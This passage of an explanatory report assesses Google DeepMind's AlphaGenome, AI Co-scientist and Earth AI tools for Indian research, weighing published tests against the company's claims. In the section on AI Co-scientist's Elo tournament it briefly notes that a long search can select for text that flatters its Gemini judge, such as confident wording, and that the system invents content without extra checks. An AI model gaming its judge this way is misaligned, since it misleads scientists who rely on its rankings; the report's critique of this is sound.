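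The same caution applies to *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells*, which also used a reporter assay. Of 166 variants in active stretches of DNA, 29 changed reporter activity. AlphaGenome's scores for gene activity did not distinguish these 29 from the rest (0.52, again close to guessing). Across all its output types, the model predicted a strong effect for 18 of the 29 (62 per cent), but also for 47 per cent of the variants that had no effect in the assay.

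AlphaGenome can also only make predictions for cell types that laboratories have already measured. Researchers studying other types have to use the closest match, as in the *TAL1* example. Even for well-measured tissues, the model predicts a gene's overall activity better than how that activity differs between tissues. It gives no estimate of how certain its predictions are. It also predicts only molecular effects. Whether a change in a gene's activity makes someone ill depends on what the gene does, how the body develops and the person's surroundings.

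Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome is not validated or approved for clinical use, and its terms forbid relying on it for medical decisions. The evidence supports that rule. A clinic would need a cut-off score above which a variant counts as probably harmful, but a member of the AlphaGenome team has written on its user forum that none is recommended. Simple mistakes can also go unnoticed. When the July preprint's author entered a position from an outdated version of the reference genome, the API gave no warning and returned a score for a mutation that could not exist at that position.

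A newer version, AlphaGenome 2, gives raw scores but no quantile scores, according to Google DeepMind's documentation, so users have one less way to judge whether a score is large. The published tests described here appear to concern the first version, so AlphaGenome 2 may have fixed some of these problems.

### South Asian genomes

Indian geneticists have plenty of variants to try the model on. GenomeIndia's researchers analysed the genomes of 9,768 healthy people from 83 groups and found nearly 130 million variants, 44 million of them missing from global databases, according to ThePrint's *Genome India project reveals global databases are missing key Indian genetic variations* (2026). The government's count has more variants but far fewer new ones, probably because the two counts used different filters and compared the data with different databases. On either count, nobody has studied millions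 of these variants, and most of those are likely to be non-coding. Sudhakaran Prabakaran, a researcher at Northeastern University, thinks work on the non-coding part of the genome could turn GenomeIndia into "a genuinely predictive tool for precision medicine", ThePrint reports.

The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Genomics and Artificial Intelligence* warns that people of European descent dominate the databases used to train AI, and that some tools perform poorly on other ancestries. However, Kosiorek, one of AlphaGenome's developers, says in the conference keynote *AlphaGenome* that the model trained on just two examples, the human and mouse reference genomes. It never learned from the differences between people, so it could not learn European differences better than Indian ones. The human reference itself combines DNA from several people.

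Another reason for optimism is that transcription factors and the splicing machinery work in much the same way in everyone, so a model that has learned how a motif works should be able to apply this to a variant found only in India. Tests by Avsec and colleagues offer some support for this. They used data from people of European, African and specifically Yoruba (West African) ancestry, and AlphaGenome beat its rivals across these groups at predicting the effects of variants on how open the DNA is. In the African data, predicted effects had a correlation of 0.74 with measured ones. They describe no test on South Asian data.

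Ancestry could still matter because it affects which variants occur together. Researchers normally insert a variant into the reference sequence, but a person in Tamil Nadu who carries it has other variants nearby, and these may strengthen or cancel its effect. A researcher can give AlphaGenome that person's full sequence, but Shen and Li and colleagues found it weak at this task. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (2026), a commentary in the journal *Cell Research*, also lists personal genomes and complex alleles among its limitations. The reference genome may also lack some Indian DNA. *The Karnataka Individual Genome Project expands the human reference landscape* reports that, as of September 2025, South Asia had no complete chromosome-level reference genome of its own, a gap that makes large rearrangements hard to find.

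Li and colleagues trained their own model on the DNA and RNA of 50 Europeans, and the benefit of this training shrank when they tested the model on 89 Yoruba people. The result doesn't apply directly to AlphaGenome, which had no such training. But an Indian team that adapted a model of this kind to individuals by fine-tuning it on European data, because that is what is available, could expect a similar drop in benefit.

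As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of AlphaGenome on GenomeIndia or any other Indian dataset. The Atlas already includes predictions for every possible single-letter change, and so for every single-letter variant that GenomeIndia found, but measurements to compare them with are hard to find. A test would need RNA or openness measurements from people whose DNA sequence is known, whereas GenomeIndia collected blood samples and data on physical traits from over 20,000 people, according to IBDC's *GenomeIndia*. IISc's *The GenomeIndia Project* describes the samples as a biobank for future use. If some of the samples are suitable for measuring RNA, a team could check whether AlphaGenome correctly predicts the direction of effect for variants found only in India.

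India's population history would make such a test easier. *A reference panel for linkage disequilibrium and genotype imputation* explains that many communities descend from small groups of founders and have married within the group ever since, so variants that are very rare elsewhere can be fairly common in them. A team could find enough carriers in one community to measure an effect that would be undetectable in a European study of the same size.

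## How AI Co-scientist generates and ranks hypotheses

AI Co-scientist, the second tool on Google's list for Indian researchers, takes a scientist's description of a problem and returns a ranked list of hypotheses in plain language, with experiments that could test them. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version, which ran on Gemini 2.0 without further training. The system combines a general-purpose model with instructions that give it different roles, web search and other tools, and a lot of computing time for each question. *Nature* published a newer paper on the system on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia.

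### From a research goal to a ranked list

The scientist starts by writing a research goal, which can be a single sentence or a longer brief with background papers, and can include preferences and limits on which experiments are possible. In one test, scientists asked for an existing drug to treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a cancer of the blood and bone marrow. They specified that the drug should stop AML cells from multiplying, particularly a cell line called MOLM-13, and asked for concentrations they could try in the laboratory.

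AI Co-scientist gives its reasoning and references to the literature for each hypothesis. It also writes an overview of the best hypotheses, which it can format like the aims page of a US grant application. During the run, the scientist can criticise a hypothesis or add a new one, which the system then ranks against its own.

Gottweis and colleagues write that they don't aim to automate science completely. In their drug tests, scientists chose which of the system's suggestions to test in the laboratory, so the results reflect their judgement as well as the system's output.

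### The seven agents

Each agent is Gemini with its own instructions. The generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web for papers and builds on what it finds. It also simulates debates, in which Gemini writes the parts of several experts who criticise and revise an idea over multiple turns.

The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. A quick review without web search removes ideas that are clearly wrong or already well known. A fuller review then uses search to check the remaining ideas against published work. In "deep verification", the agent splits a hypothesis into its underlying assumptions and checks each one separately. For a leukaemia drug, these might be that the drug blocks a certain protein, that the cancer cells need this protein, and that patients could tolerate a high enough dose. If one assumption is false, the agent judges whether the hypothesis can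 survive without it. In a "simulation review", Gemini describes step by step how the proposed mechanism would unfold, without running a physical or chemical simulation.

The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and keeps a rating for each, as in a chess league.

The evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on highly rated ones. It may combine two of them, simplify one, or extend an idea to a related problem. The originals stay in the ranking, so a rewrite can't replace a good idea unless it ranks higher.

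The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are. This helps the system spot near-duplicates and pair similar ideas in the tournament. Comparing similar ideas is more informative than comparing, for example, a drug with a gene therapy.

The meta-review agent looks for patterns across the reviews and debates. If reviewers keep objecting that proposed experiments lack a control group, the agent adds this criticism to the other agents' prompts for the next round. Google calls this a "self-improving loop". The improvement consists of the added prompt text and lasts for one research goal, and Gemini itself does not change. The meta-review agent also writes the final overview.

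The supervisor agent turns the scientist's goal into a plan, assigns tasks to the other agents and allocates their computing time, using running statistics such as how many hypotheses still need a review. The agents work in parallel and store their results in a shared memory, so a long run can continue after an interruption.

### The tournament

AI Co-scientist rates hypotheses with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised to rate chess players. A player gains more points for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one. In AI Co-scientist, every new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points.

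In each match, Gemini compares two hypotheses and their reviews, then picks the better hypothesis by criteria such as novelty and likely correctness. It compares highly rated hypotheses through a simulated debate over several turns, but uses a single comparison for lower-rated ones to save computing time.

In the standard Elo system, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

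expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes according to how far the result differs from this expectation:

new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (result − expected score of A)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The constant K sets how much each match can change a rating. This example uses 32, a common choice in chess, though Google's system may use another value.

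Suppose hypothesis A has just entered with 1,200 points and meets hypothesis B, which has 1,400. A's expected score, or its estimated chance of winning, is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), about 0.24. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), about 24 points, and rises to 1,224, while B falls to 1,376. If A loses, it drops about 8 points to 1,192, a smaller change because a loss was more likely.

### Why a high rating is not evidence of truth

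In AI Co-scientist, a hypothesis wins a match when Gemini judges its text to be better than another's, so the ranking isn't based on objective results as a chess rating is. If Gemini has learned something false about a protein, a hypothesis that relies on the same error may win repeatedly. More matches make the ranking more stable, but they can't correct an error that affects Gemini's judgement in every match.

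The ratings are also purely relative, so a hypothesis can rank first even if all of them are false. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any expected score, which means a rating of 1,700 has no fixed meaning.

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a competing system that learns mechanisms from experiments. The system keeps a probability for each candidate mechanism and chooses experiments that would tell the candidates apart. *Model Discovery Agent* points out that AI Co-scientist has no such probabilities and doesn't calculate how well a hypothesis fits measured data. Instead, AI Co-scientist searches for text that scores well with its own judge. A long search also risks selecting for whatever raises the judge's score, including confident wording and a neat story.

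Google's main evidence that the system improves with computing time relies on automated ratings. The February 2025 paper tracks these ratings over 203 research goals and finds that the best hypotheses scored higher as the system ran for longer. The system also scored higher than other leading models on 15 goals that experts had written. Both results show that Gemini rated the later hypotheses and the system's own answers higher, but not that these were more often true.

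Two other tests compared the ratings with an outside standard. Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right about 78 per cent of the time. The rating is therefore somewhat informative when Gemini could work out the answer from existing knowledge. A research hypothesis is harder to judge because nobody knows the answer yet.

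In the other test, experts compared the system's output with that of three other models on 11 of the 15 goals, a very small sample. They preferred AI Co-scientist overall, but only narrowly. Its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and random ordering would give 2.5. The experts rated its novelty at 3.64 out of 5 and its impact at 3.09.

The review *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a weak link between how plausible a sentence sounds and whether it is true. It recommends separating the part of a system that proposes ideas from the part that accepts them, and using independent modules to check novelty, test logical consistency and reject ideas that no experiment could distinguish. AI Co-scientist has a separate reviewer, but it is not fully independent because it is another copy of Gemini and only its instructions differ.

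### Drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia

Google arranged three sets of experiments to test AI Co-scientist's hypotheses. University scientists took part, but leaders of the liver and bacterial research also co-authored Google's paper, in which Gottweis and colleagues describe the validation as external and independent.

For AML, the aim was drug repurposing, or finding new uses for existing drugs, which is attractive because much of the safety work may already be done. The system proposed candidates, specialists reviewed them and chose some to test, and laboratory staff exposed AML cells to each chosen drug at a range of concentrations. The main measure was the IC50, the concentration that halves the cells' activity, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug.

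Some of the candidates already had supporting laboratory evidence. The best known is binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug, which had an IC50 as low as 7 nanomolar in AML cells, a very low concentration that doctors can reach in patients. But doctors had already tried binimetinib in AML patients before Google's test, so the result confirmed that the system could pick a sensible drug but did not reveal a new one.

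Google listed other candidates as completely novel, including KIRA6 and leflunomide. KIRA6 inhibited all three AML cell lines the laboratory tested it on, but it was weakest in MOLM-13, the cell line named in the system's hypothesis. KIRA6 is a research compound, not an approved drug. It blocks a protein involved in cell stress, but chemists have found that it also blocks several other proteins. The experiment therefore shows that KIRA6 harms these cells, but doesn't show that it does so through the mechanism the system proposed.

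Leflunomide, an arthritis drug, is a doubtful example of novelty. It blocks an enzyme called DHODH. In 2016, Sykes and colleagues reported in the journal *Cell* that blocking this enzyme makes AML cells mature and slows the disease in mice. Anyone who knew that result and how leflunomide works could have suggested the drug for AML.

The drugs may still be useful, and the *Nature* paper added combinations of drugs that work better together than separately. But all these tests used cells in a dish, where many cancer drugs do well, and none seems to have compared the system's choices with drugs that specialists had picked without it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready for an experiment for a broader discovery. A claim about treatment would need support from animal studies and clinical trials, because a low IC50 only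 supports a claim about one compound in certain cells.

### Targets for liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue made mainly by cells called myofibroblasts. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University asked the system for a new hypothesis about which epigenetic changes help these cells form. Epigenetic changes alter how a cell uses its genes without altering the DNA sequence.

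The system proposed three targets, each a protein or group of proteins that controls access to genes. The laboratory tested drugs against each target in hepatic organoids, small clusters of human liver cells that reproduce some of the liver's structure. Researchers triggered scarring in the organoids with a signalling protein, added a drug, and measured how much scarring followed.

Drugs against two of the three targets, a family of enzymes called histone deacetylases and a protein called BRD4, reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of the effective drugs, vorinostat, already has US approval for a type of lymphoma. Organoids are a more realistic test than a single layer of cancer cells, though they lack a blood supply and an immune system, both of which affect scarring in patients.

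The laboratory result is good, but the targets were not new. Ding and colleagues published "BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis" in *PNAS* in 2015, and other groups had studied histone deacetylases in the same disease. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the British company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* in March 2025 that all the drugs were already well established as antifibrotic. The test is evidence that the system can select promising targets from the literature, which would save a newcomer to the field some time. It gives little support to Google's description of the targets as novel.

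### How genetic elements spread between bacteria

The third test was to explain a finding that biologists had made but not yet published. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and can move to other bacteria. Such mobile DNA can carry genes that make bacteria more dangerous or resistant to drugs.

A cf-PICI needs phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to travel. A typical phage has a protein shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid but no tail, so it has to take a tail from a phage. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that nearly identical cf-PICIs turned up in many bacterial species.

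Penadés's team had found the explanation through experiments. The capsids can join with tails from different phages, including phages that infect other species. With a new tail, the cf-PICI can enter bacteria it otherwise could not.

The researchers then gave AI Co-scientist a short background document and asked it why cf-PICIs occur in so many species. Two days later, its top hypothesis was that the capsids interact with a wide range of phage tails. It also offered other explanations, including that the capsid interacts with the bacterial membrane. Penadés told the BBC that he had asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and that Google said it did not.

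Google contrasts these two days with about ten years of work by the scientists. The comparison is misleading because those years included the experiments that established the answer and much of the research that made it possible to ask the question. AI Co-scientist did no experiments, and without the team's results, its top hypothesis would have been one of several plausible ideas.

### The dispute over the bacterial answer

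The main objection is that the system had been given most of the answer. In 2023, Penadés's group published a paper in *Cell Host & Microbe* whose title already states that these elements steal phage tails to spread in nature. According to *New Scientist*, the researchers included this paper in the material they gave the system. It is a short step from "cf-PICIs take tails from phages" to "cf-PICIs take tails from many kinds of phage", especially when the question is how they reach many species.

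Penadés accepted much of this. He told *New Scientist*, "Everything was already published, but in different bits." But he said the system had put the bits together, which his own team had at first failed to do. In 2023 the researchers believed that a cf-PICI could use tails only from phages in the same cell. This assumption kept them from the right idea, and the system either rejected it or failed to notice it. The researchers later learned that cf-PICI capsids could also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés also valued the system's other hypotheses, and his team began to investigate one it had never considered.

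Google states that the conclusion was unpublished, and critics state that its main ingredients were in print. Both seem right about these facts, but they disagree about what should be called novel.

The bacterial hypothesis is a good combination of old ideas rather than a new idea, but such combinations can still lead to new and useful conclusions. For example, in 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers linked fish oil to changes in the blood, such as lower viscosity, and that another set linked the opposite changes to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No paper had connected the two. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave some support.

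A more novel hypothesis would introduce something absent from the published premises, such as an unknown type of molecule or a mechanism with no close precedent. None of the three tests includes such a hypothesis. Leflunomide and BRD4 do not even meet Swanson's standard, because other researchers had already published the connection.

Recombination is still useful because biologists publish far more than anyone can read, and a geneticist may never see a paper on phage tails. Selection is the hard part, since a large literature allows millions of combinations and most are worthless. Three examples from collaborators aren't enough to measure how well AI Co-scientist selects. That would require a count of all the hypotheses that laboratories tested, including the failures, and a comparison with ideas chosen by experts.

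### Later versions and outside use

In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) made the system available to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation, so scientists who were not Google collaborators could try it on their own problems. Four parts of Google developed the tool, and the company now calls the underlying system Co-Scientist.

The new *Nature* paper did not broaden the evidence much. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that Google says the system will also work for physics but presents only biological data. It adds that most of the hypotheses are straightforward claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. Such claims are a sensible place to start because they are easy to test, but success with them is little evidence that the system can solve problems in materials science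 or cosmology.

On the same day, *Nature* published a paper on Robin, a rival system from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Robin can analyse data from some kinds of biological experiment and then revise its hypotheses in response. Co-Scientist's tournament lacks this source of correction, so the scientist has to interpret the results and bring them back as feedback.

Later work has extended Co-Scientist to tasks where a computer can check the result. In one, the system designed a new way for AI models to use computing time when answering medical questions. The design outperformed six leading models on HealthBench, a test of such answers. The system could learn from benchmark scores, which are a firmer basis than a debate over two texts. Researchers also had it write entire scientific papers. In a double-blind study with 30 specialists and 450 reviews, extra checking modules reduced both hallucination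 (invented content) and plagiarism, which also confirms that the system is prone to both without such checks.

In 2025, Gottweis and colleagues acknowledged several reasons AI Co-scientist can fail. The system relies mainly on open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind a paywall and present a known idea as new. It also has access to few negative results, because scientists seldom publish them, so a drug that three laboratories tried without success may look untested. Gemini can also misread a paper or invent a supporting fact, and the reviewing agents may miss the error. The safest response for a scientist is to search for earlier work and check the cited papers before spending money on an experiment.

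There is still little independent evidence on how often Co-Scientist helps. *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (Meares, 2026) describes work by outside researchers, but it was published on Google's own blog, and a company will naturally pick encouraging cases. As of December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a trial comparing scientists who used Co-Scientist with those who did not, or a count of how many of its suggestions failed in the laboratory.

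## How Earth AI combines satellite, weather and population data

Earth AI, the third tool on Google's list for Indian researchers, is a collection of models and datasets about the planet. Google built many of them over several years, for purposes such as flood forecasting and wildfire detection, before naming the collection. In *Earth AI*, Bell, Aides and colleagues (2025) sort the models into imagery, population and environment. They add an agent, based on Gemini, that breaks a question into steps and calls the models it needs.

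Combining satellite, weather and population data is useful because questions about disasters usually involve more than one subject. A cyclone model can predict where strong winds will hit, but it has no data on who lives there. An analyst can combine the forecast with a population map by hand, but this takes time and some training. Google designed the agent to do this work in response to a plain-language question.

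### The parts of the collection

| Part | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Remote Sensing Foundations | Finds and labels objects in satellite and aerial images from a text description |
| AlphaEarth Foundations | A yearly summary of every 10-metre square of land, based on satellite images, radar and climate data |
| Population Dynamics Foundations | A summary of the people and surroundings of each postcode or similar region |
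| Weather and hazard models | Forecasts of weather, river floods and cyclones |
| Geospatial Reasoning agent | Plans the steps, calls the other parts and writes the answer |

AlphaEarth and the population model both produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe places. Similar places have similar lists. Researchers can use these embeddings as inputs to other models. For example, a researcher who knows the rate of a disease in 80 districts could train a small model to link those rates to the districts' embeddings, then use it to estimate the rate in 20 others where it is unknown.

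The population embeddings draw on maps, weather, air quality, how busy places are and what people search for on Google. The international version covers 17 countries, including India. For this version, Google counted search topics instead of search phrases, which makes regions with different languages comparable.

Bell and colleagues tested these embeddings by hiding a fifth of each country's regions and predicting their elevation, night-time lights, population density and tree cover. India's average score was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for all 17 countries and 0.63 for Nigeria. But global maps of all four variables already exist, and Bell and colleagues report no Indian test on illness or income, where predictions would be more useful. The search data may also represent poor districts badly, since people who are rarely online contribute little to it.

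The imagery models can search for objects they were not trained to find. On DOTA, a standard set of aerial images, Google's detector scored 32 per cent without any examples of the target objects, while the general-purpose model it was based on scored 14 per cent. With 30 labelled examples per category, the detector's score rose to 54 per cent.

Some Earth AI tools do not work in India. As of October, the geospatial reasoning agent's text search over high-resolution imagery and its tool for finding regions with similar populations covered only the United States (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026, *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*).

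### From a cyclone forecast to a list of districts

Suppose an official wants to know which districts face both a cyclone and a vulnerable population. The closest published example concerns Hurricane Helene, which hit Florida in September 2024. Bell and colleagues asked the agent which Florida counties with more than 20,000 people would experience hurricane-force winds, according to the forecast of 23 September. The agent worked in four steps:

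1. It retrieved the forecast from Google's experimental cyclone model and extracted the area of hurricane-force winds.
2. It retrieved Florida's counties and their populations from Data Commons, Google's library of public statistics, which took the figures from the US Census Bureau.
3. It removed the counties with 20,000 people or fewer.
4. It checked which of the remaining county boundaries overlapped with the wind area, and found four.

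In this example, the cyclone model made the prediction, Gemini chose the tools and wrote up the result, and the remaining steps were a table lookup and ordinary geometry.

The official would then need another step to find out whether a large population is also a vulnerable one. When asked about floods in Alaska, the agent found the postcodes inside the forecast flood area and then looked up household income and the share of people over 60. It returned three postcodes, including one where 69 per cent of people were over 60 and the average household income was about $52,000. Bell and colleagues ran this question ten times. Eight answers got full marks and two got zero, so someone who asks only once can't count on a good answer.

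The wind forecast should be available for a cyclone approaching Odisha, on India's east coast, because Google has also used the cyclone model for a typhoon in the Philippines. The vulnerability figures are a bigger problem because India's last completed census was in 2011. The agent could do every step correctly and still rank districts using 15-year-old population figures.

### Google's own evaluations

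Bell and colleagues compared the agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had web search, Google Maps and a tool for running code. On 100 factual questions, the agent scored 0.82 out of 1 and Gemini scored 0.50. The gap was wider on questions that required some analysis, where the agent scored 0.74 and Gemini scored 0.33.

They also wrote ten questions about crises, nine on the United States and one on the Philippines. The agent averaged 0.87 and Gemini 0.38, excluding one question for which Gemini couldn't find the data. Another Gemini model marked the answers against set criteria, many of which were about whether the answer relied on "authoritative" data. Its instructions listed Google's flood and cyclone forecasts as examples. The agent could query those forecasts directly, while the comparison model had to search the web for them. Access to good data benefits users, but this scoring makes it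 hard to tell how much better the agent reasons.

Slonim and colleagues dealt with this by adding one layer at a time to the same model. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, out of 100.

| Test | Gemini alone | With search, maps and code | With Earth AI's tools | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 open-ended problems based on real use | 0 | 3.3 | 52.2 | 62.7 |
| 220 questions with definite answers | 40.5 | 40.0 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
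| CBGB, 44 calculations from satellite data | 12.9 | 19.7 | 87.9 | 86.4 |
| UnivEARTH, 140 yes-or-no questions | 93.6 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.1 |

Google wrote the first two tests and researchers outside the project wrote the other two, but Google ran all four. The tools account for most of the improvement. The full agent also has instructions for handling problems and writes a plan before it uses any geographic tool, whereas the 2025 agent chose each step after seeing the result of the last. These additions helped only on the open-ended problems, and with an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, they lowered the score there from 50.8 to 47.6.

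UnivEARTH no longer measures much. Its questions come from published NASA articles, and Gemini can answer nearly all of them from memory.

The jump from 3.3 to 62.7 on the open-ended problems is striking but needs two qualifications. First, Google cut off the comparison model's code from the internet, so it couldn't download public satellite data. Slonim and colleagues acknowledge that a version with this access would be a useful comparison. Such a version might do much better. Second, the automated judge had instructions not to check whether the final numbers were correct. It compared the agent's steps with a workflow that Google had merged from three independent experts' plans. A score of 62.7 therefore means the agent did much of what an expert would do, not that it was right 63 per cent of the time. Slonim and colleagues recommend treating its output as "a first draft that experts can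 review".

### Tests by outside partners

All the outside tests that Bell and colleagues report concern the population model. Researchers at the University of Oxford used it to forecast dengue in Brazil. Adding its embeddings to TimesFM, Google's general forecasting model, raised the share of variation explained six months ahead from 0.50 to 0.69. But a combination of several models scored 0.85 without the embeddings and 0.90 with them, so a team that already has good forecasts would gain much less than one using TimesFM alone.

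In a preliminary study, the Institute for Disease Modeling added the embeddings to a model of polio risk in Nigeria. The new model fitted the data better, and the predicted risk at least doubled or halved in 18 per cent of local government areas. Only later case counts could show whether the new predictions were more accurate. None of the outside tests used Indian data.

Google has found a modest benefit from combining models. AlphaEarth and the population model each explained 54 per cent of the variation in a set of US disaster-risk scores on their own, and 60 per cent together.

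Bellwether, a project at Google's research lab X, has a system that predicts which buildings a storm will damage. Three days before Hurricane Ian reached land in 2022, it would have predicted damage to 2,575 buildings in a sample where the storm damaged 2,496, an error of 3 per cent. The system was much less accurate about individual buildings. In a broader test on past storms, 43 per cent of the buildings it marked as damaged were undamaged, and it missed 40 per cent of those that were damaged. Such a forecast could help a government set a relief budget, but it would be a poor guide to which houses need help.

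### Field maps for Indian farms

In the February announcement, Hassabis and colleagues describe the farming and electricity work separately from Earth AI, though the two overlap. Bell and colleagues include farmland mapping among Earth AI's imagery models, and Slonim and colleagues count WeatherNext as an Earth AI model that the agent can call. But Indian organisations get the farm data through separate APIs that aren't among the agent's tools, so the agent's test scores don't measure the quality of that data.

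Google offers two free farm APIs. Agricultural Landscape Understanding (ALU) identifies field boundaries from satellite images. Agricultural Monitoring and Event Detection (AMED) adds each field's crop, size, and sowing and harvest dates, with three years of history, according to Outlook Business' *Google Launches AI Tools for Indian Farms and Cultural Diversity*. Google built both for India first and extended them to Malaysia, Vietnam, Indonesia and Japan in October 2025, as Talekar, Singh and Montgomery (2025) announced in *Sowing Seeds of Agri AI models, from India to APAC*.

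Hassabis and colleagues say the users include state and central government bodies and an Indian think tank, the Council on Energy, Environment and Water. They don't name the government bodies or say what any of them does with the data.

TerraStack, a start-up that began at IIT Bombay, uses ALU's field boundaries in a system meant to support rural lending, update land records and assess farms' exposure to climate risk. Business Standard's *Google focuses on India's farms and languages in new AI initiatives* reported that the company was still exploring AMED for lending in July 2025. Rural Voice's *How India-first Google AI models are driving local impact and going global* reported that by August 2026 it was using both APIs and its platform had mapped more than 140 million hectares. That is close to the total area on which India grows crops, but the figure doesn't show how often the boundaries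 are right or whether farmers have received loans as a result, which a lender would also want to know.

Google's *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI* also credits TerraStack's system with detecting possible encroachment and changes in land ownership. Satellite images can provide only indirect evidence of either. If a farmer sells a whole field and the buyer keeps the same edges, the sale won't show in the image. Boundaries can also move without a sale, such as when two brothers decide to farm their plots together. Any alert would need to be checked against land records, some of which are out of date.

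Small fields make the mapping harder. In a study of Telangana, *Satellite-based Rabi rice paddy field mapping in India* (2025) found that 79.3 per cent of paddy fields were smaller than 0.2 hectares. A square field of that size is about 45 metres across and covers about 20 pixels in free satellite images with 10-metre pixels. Most of those pixels lie along the field's edge and include part of the neighbouring field. *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10m resolution* (2026), which describes a rival map, notes that a single shape on that map may be part of a field or several small fields together.

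Finer images help, and Google's imagery models can use pixels as small as 10 centimetres. But people must still draw correct boundaries by hand to train a model and check its output, and such ground data is scarce for small farms. *Fields of the Planet* (2026) notes that few test datasets combine wide coverage with images fine enough to separate smallholders' plots. *Delineate Anything Flow* (2025), which presents another field-mapping system, acknowledges that its training data is mostly European and recommends local checks before relying on the system in regions of small farms. Google's decision to start with India should help ALU here, but an accuracy figure averaged over all Indian fields could hide poor results on the smallest, whose owners often have the most trouble getting credit.

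### WeatherNext and wind power

WeatherNext is Google's family of AI weather models. A conventional forecast solves physical equations on a supercomputer, while WeatherNext learned from decades of past weather how conditions tend to develop. The 2023 version forecast up to 10 days ahead and was more accurate than the leading European model, according to Open Climate Fix's *AI-Based Weather Forecasting is Enabling the Renewable Energy Transition*. The newest version dates from September. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) calls its forecasts experimental and tells users to rely on official warnings when lives are at risk.

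Open Climate Fix, a nonprofit, turns weather forecasts into forecasts of solar and wind power. Its customers include the state grid operator in Rajasthan, for which it predicts wind generation for the next day and within the day. Grid operators need these forecasts because they must arrange for other power stations to fill any gap when the wind drops. Wind farms also pay penalties when their output differs too much from their schedule.

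The "up to 8%" improvement in the February announcement refers to the accuracy of these power forecasts, not to the electricity turbines produced or the accuracy of the weather forecast itself. The figure comes from a test on historical generation data, in which Open Climate Fix added WeatherNext to its existing wind forecast for Indian state operators (Open Climate Fix, 2026). In January it was still moving the system into live operation. Eight per cent was the best result, and Open Climate Fix gives no average. It also doesn't say how it measured accuracy, how far ahead it was forecasting or which weather data it used for comparison.

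For a rough sense of scale, an earlier Indian wind forecast in Open Climate Fix's *India-Forecast-App* had an error of about 7.15 per cent of maximum generation. If WeatherNext reduced an error of this size by 8 per cent, the new error would be about 6.6 per cent. For wind farms that can generate 1,000 megawatts, the typical error would shrink from about 72 megawatts to 66. The 8 per cent could not mean eight percentage points from this starting point, because the error would fall below zero. Even a reduction of six megawatts per thousand could be worth a lot to an operator that makes a forecast every day for a whole state.

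Open Climate Fix also reports that its wind forecast reduced penalties at the energy company Adani Green by 13 per cent on average. The saving came from the forecast already in use, so it is not evidence for WeatherNext.

Another Google model, the open-source NeuralGCM, has reached far more people in India. According to Hudson, the government used it with AI systems from the European weather centre and decades of rainfall data to send monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers. The programme was not part of the February announcement. Farmers deciding when to plant need to know the date when continuous rain will start locally. A general accuracy score can miss errors in that date, so *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tests six AI weather models on it.

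### Errors that pass from one model to the next

When the agent combines several models, a mistake in an early step affects every later one. Bell and colleagues saw this when they asked the agent which schools and shops were in the parts of Lahaina, Hawaii, damaged by the 2023 wildfire. The agent reasoned in the same way each time, but its list of buildings changed whenever the imagery model marked different squares of the map as burnt. If an answer needed three independent steps, each right 90 per cent of the time, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time.

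The final answer can also look more certain than the forecast behind it. Google's cyclone model generates 50 possible scenarios for a storm, some of which may miss a given district entirely. A list of districts inside one wind area doesn't show the variation between scenarios, and it leaves out a district just outside the boundary even if its risk is almost the same as its neighbour's.

Missing data adds to the problem. Bell and colleagues hid regions at random in their population tests, so most of the hidden regions probably had neighbours with known values. They acknowledge that real gaps may not be random. A survey might miss a whole remote area or a flooded district, leaving the model with no similar places nearby to learn from. When the agent can't find the right data, it may substitute other data, such as the population of a whole district for the number of people in the flooded part.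 Slonim and colleagues instruct it to disclose such substitutions.

Open Climate Fix has an advantage here because grid operators measure how much power the turbines actually produced. If WeatherNext regularly predicts too much wind at one site, Open Climate Fix can train its power model to correct for it. An official who asks about a cyclone has no such record and may not find out which step was wrong until after the storm. But the agent can list its sources, so the official can at least check the wind map and the population table separately before sending out relief teams.

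## Google DeepMind's agreements with other governments

The tools that Google DeepMind promised Indian researchers also appear in its agreements with the United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea and Singapore, and in an offer to European researchers. The British and American deals came two months before the Indian one, and the others came after it.

### The programme from December 2025 to October 2026

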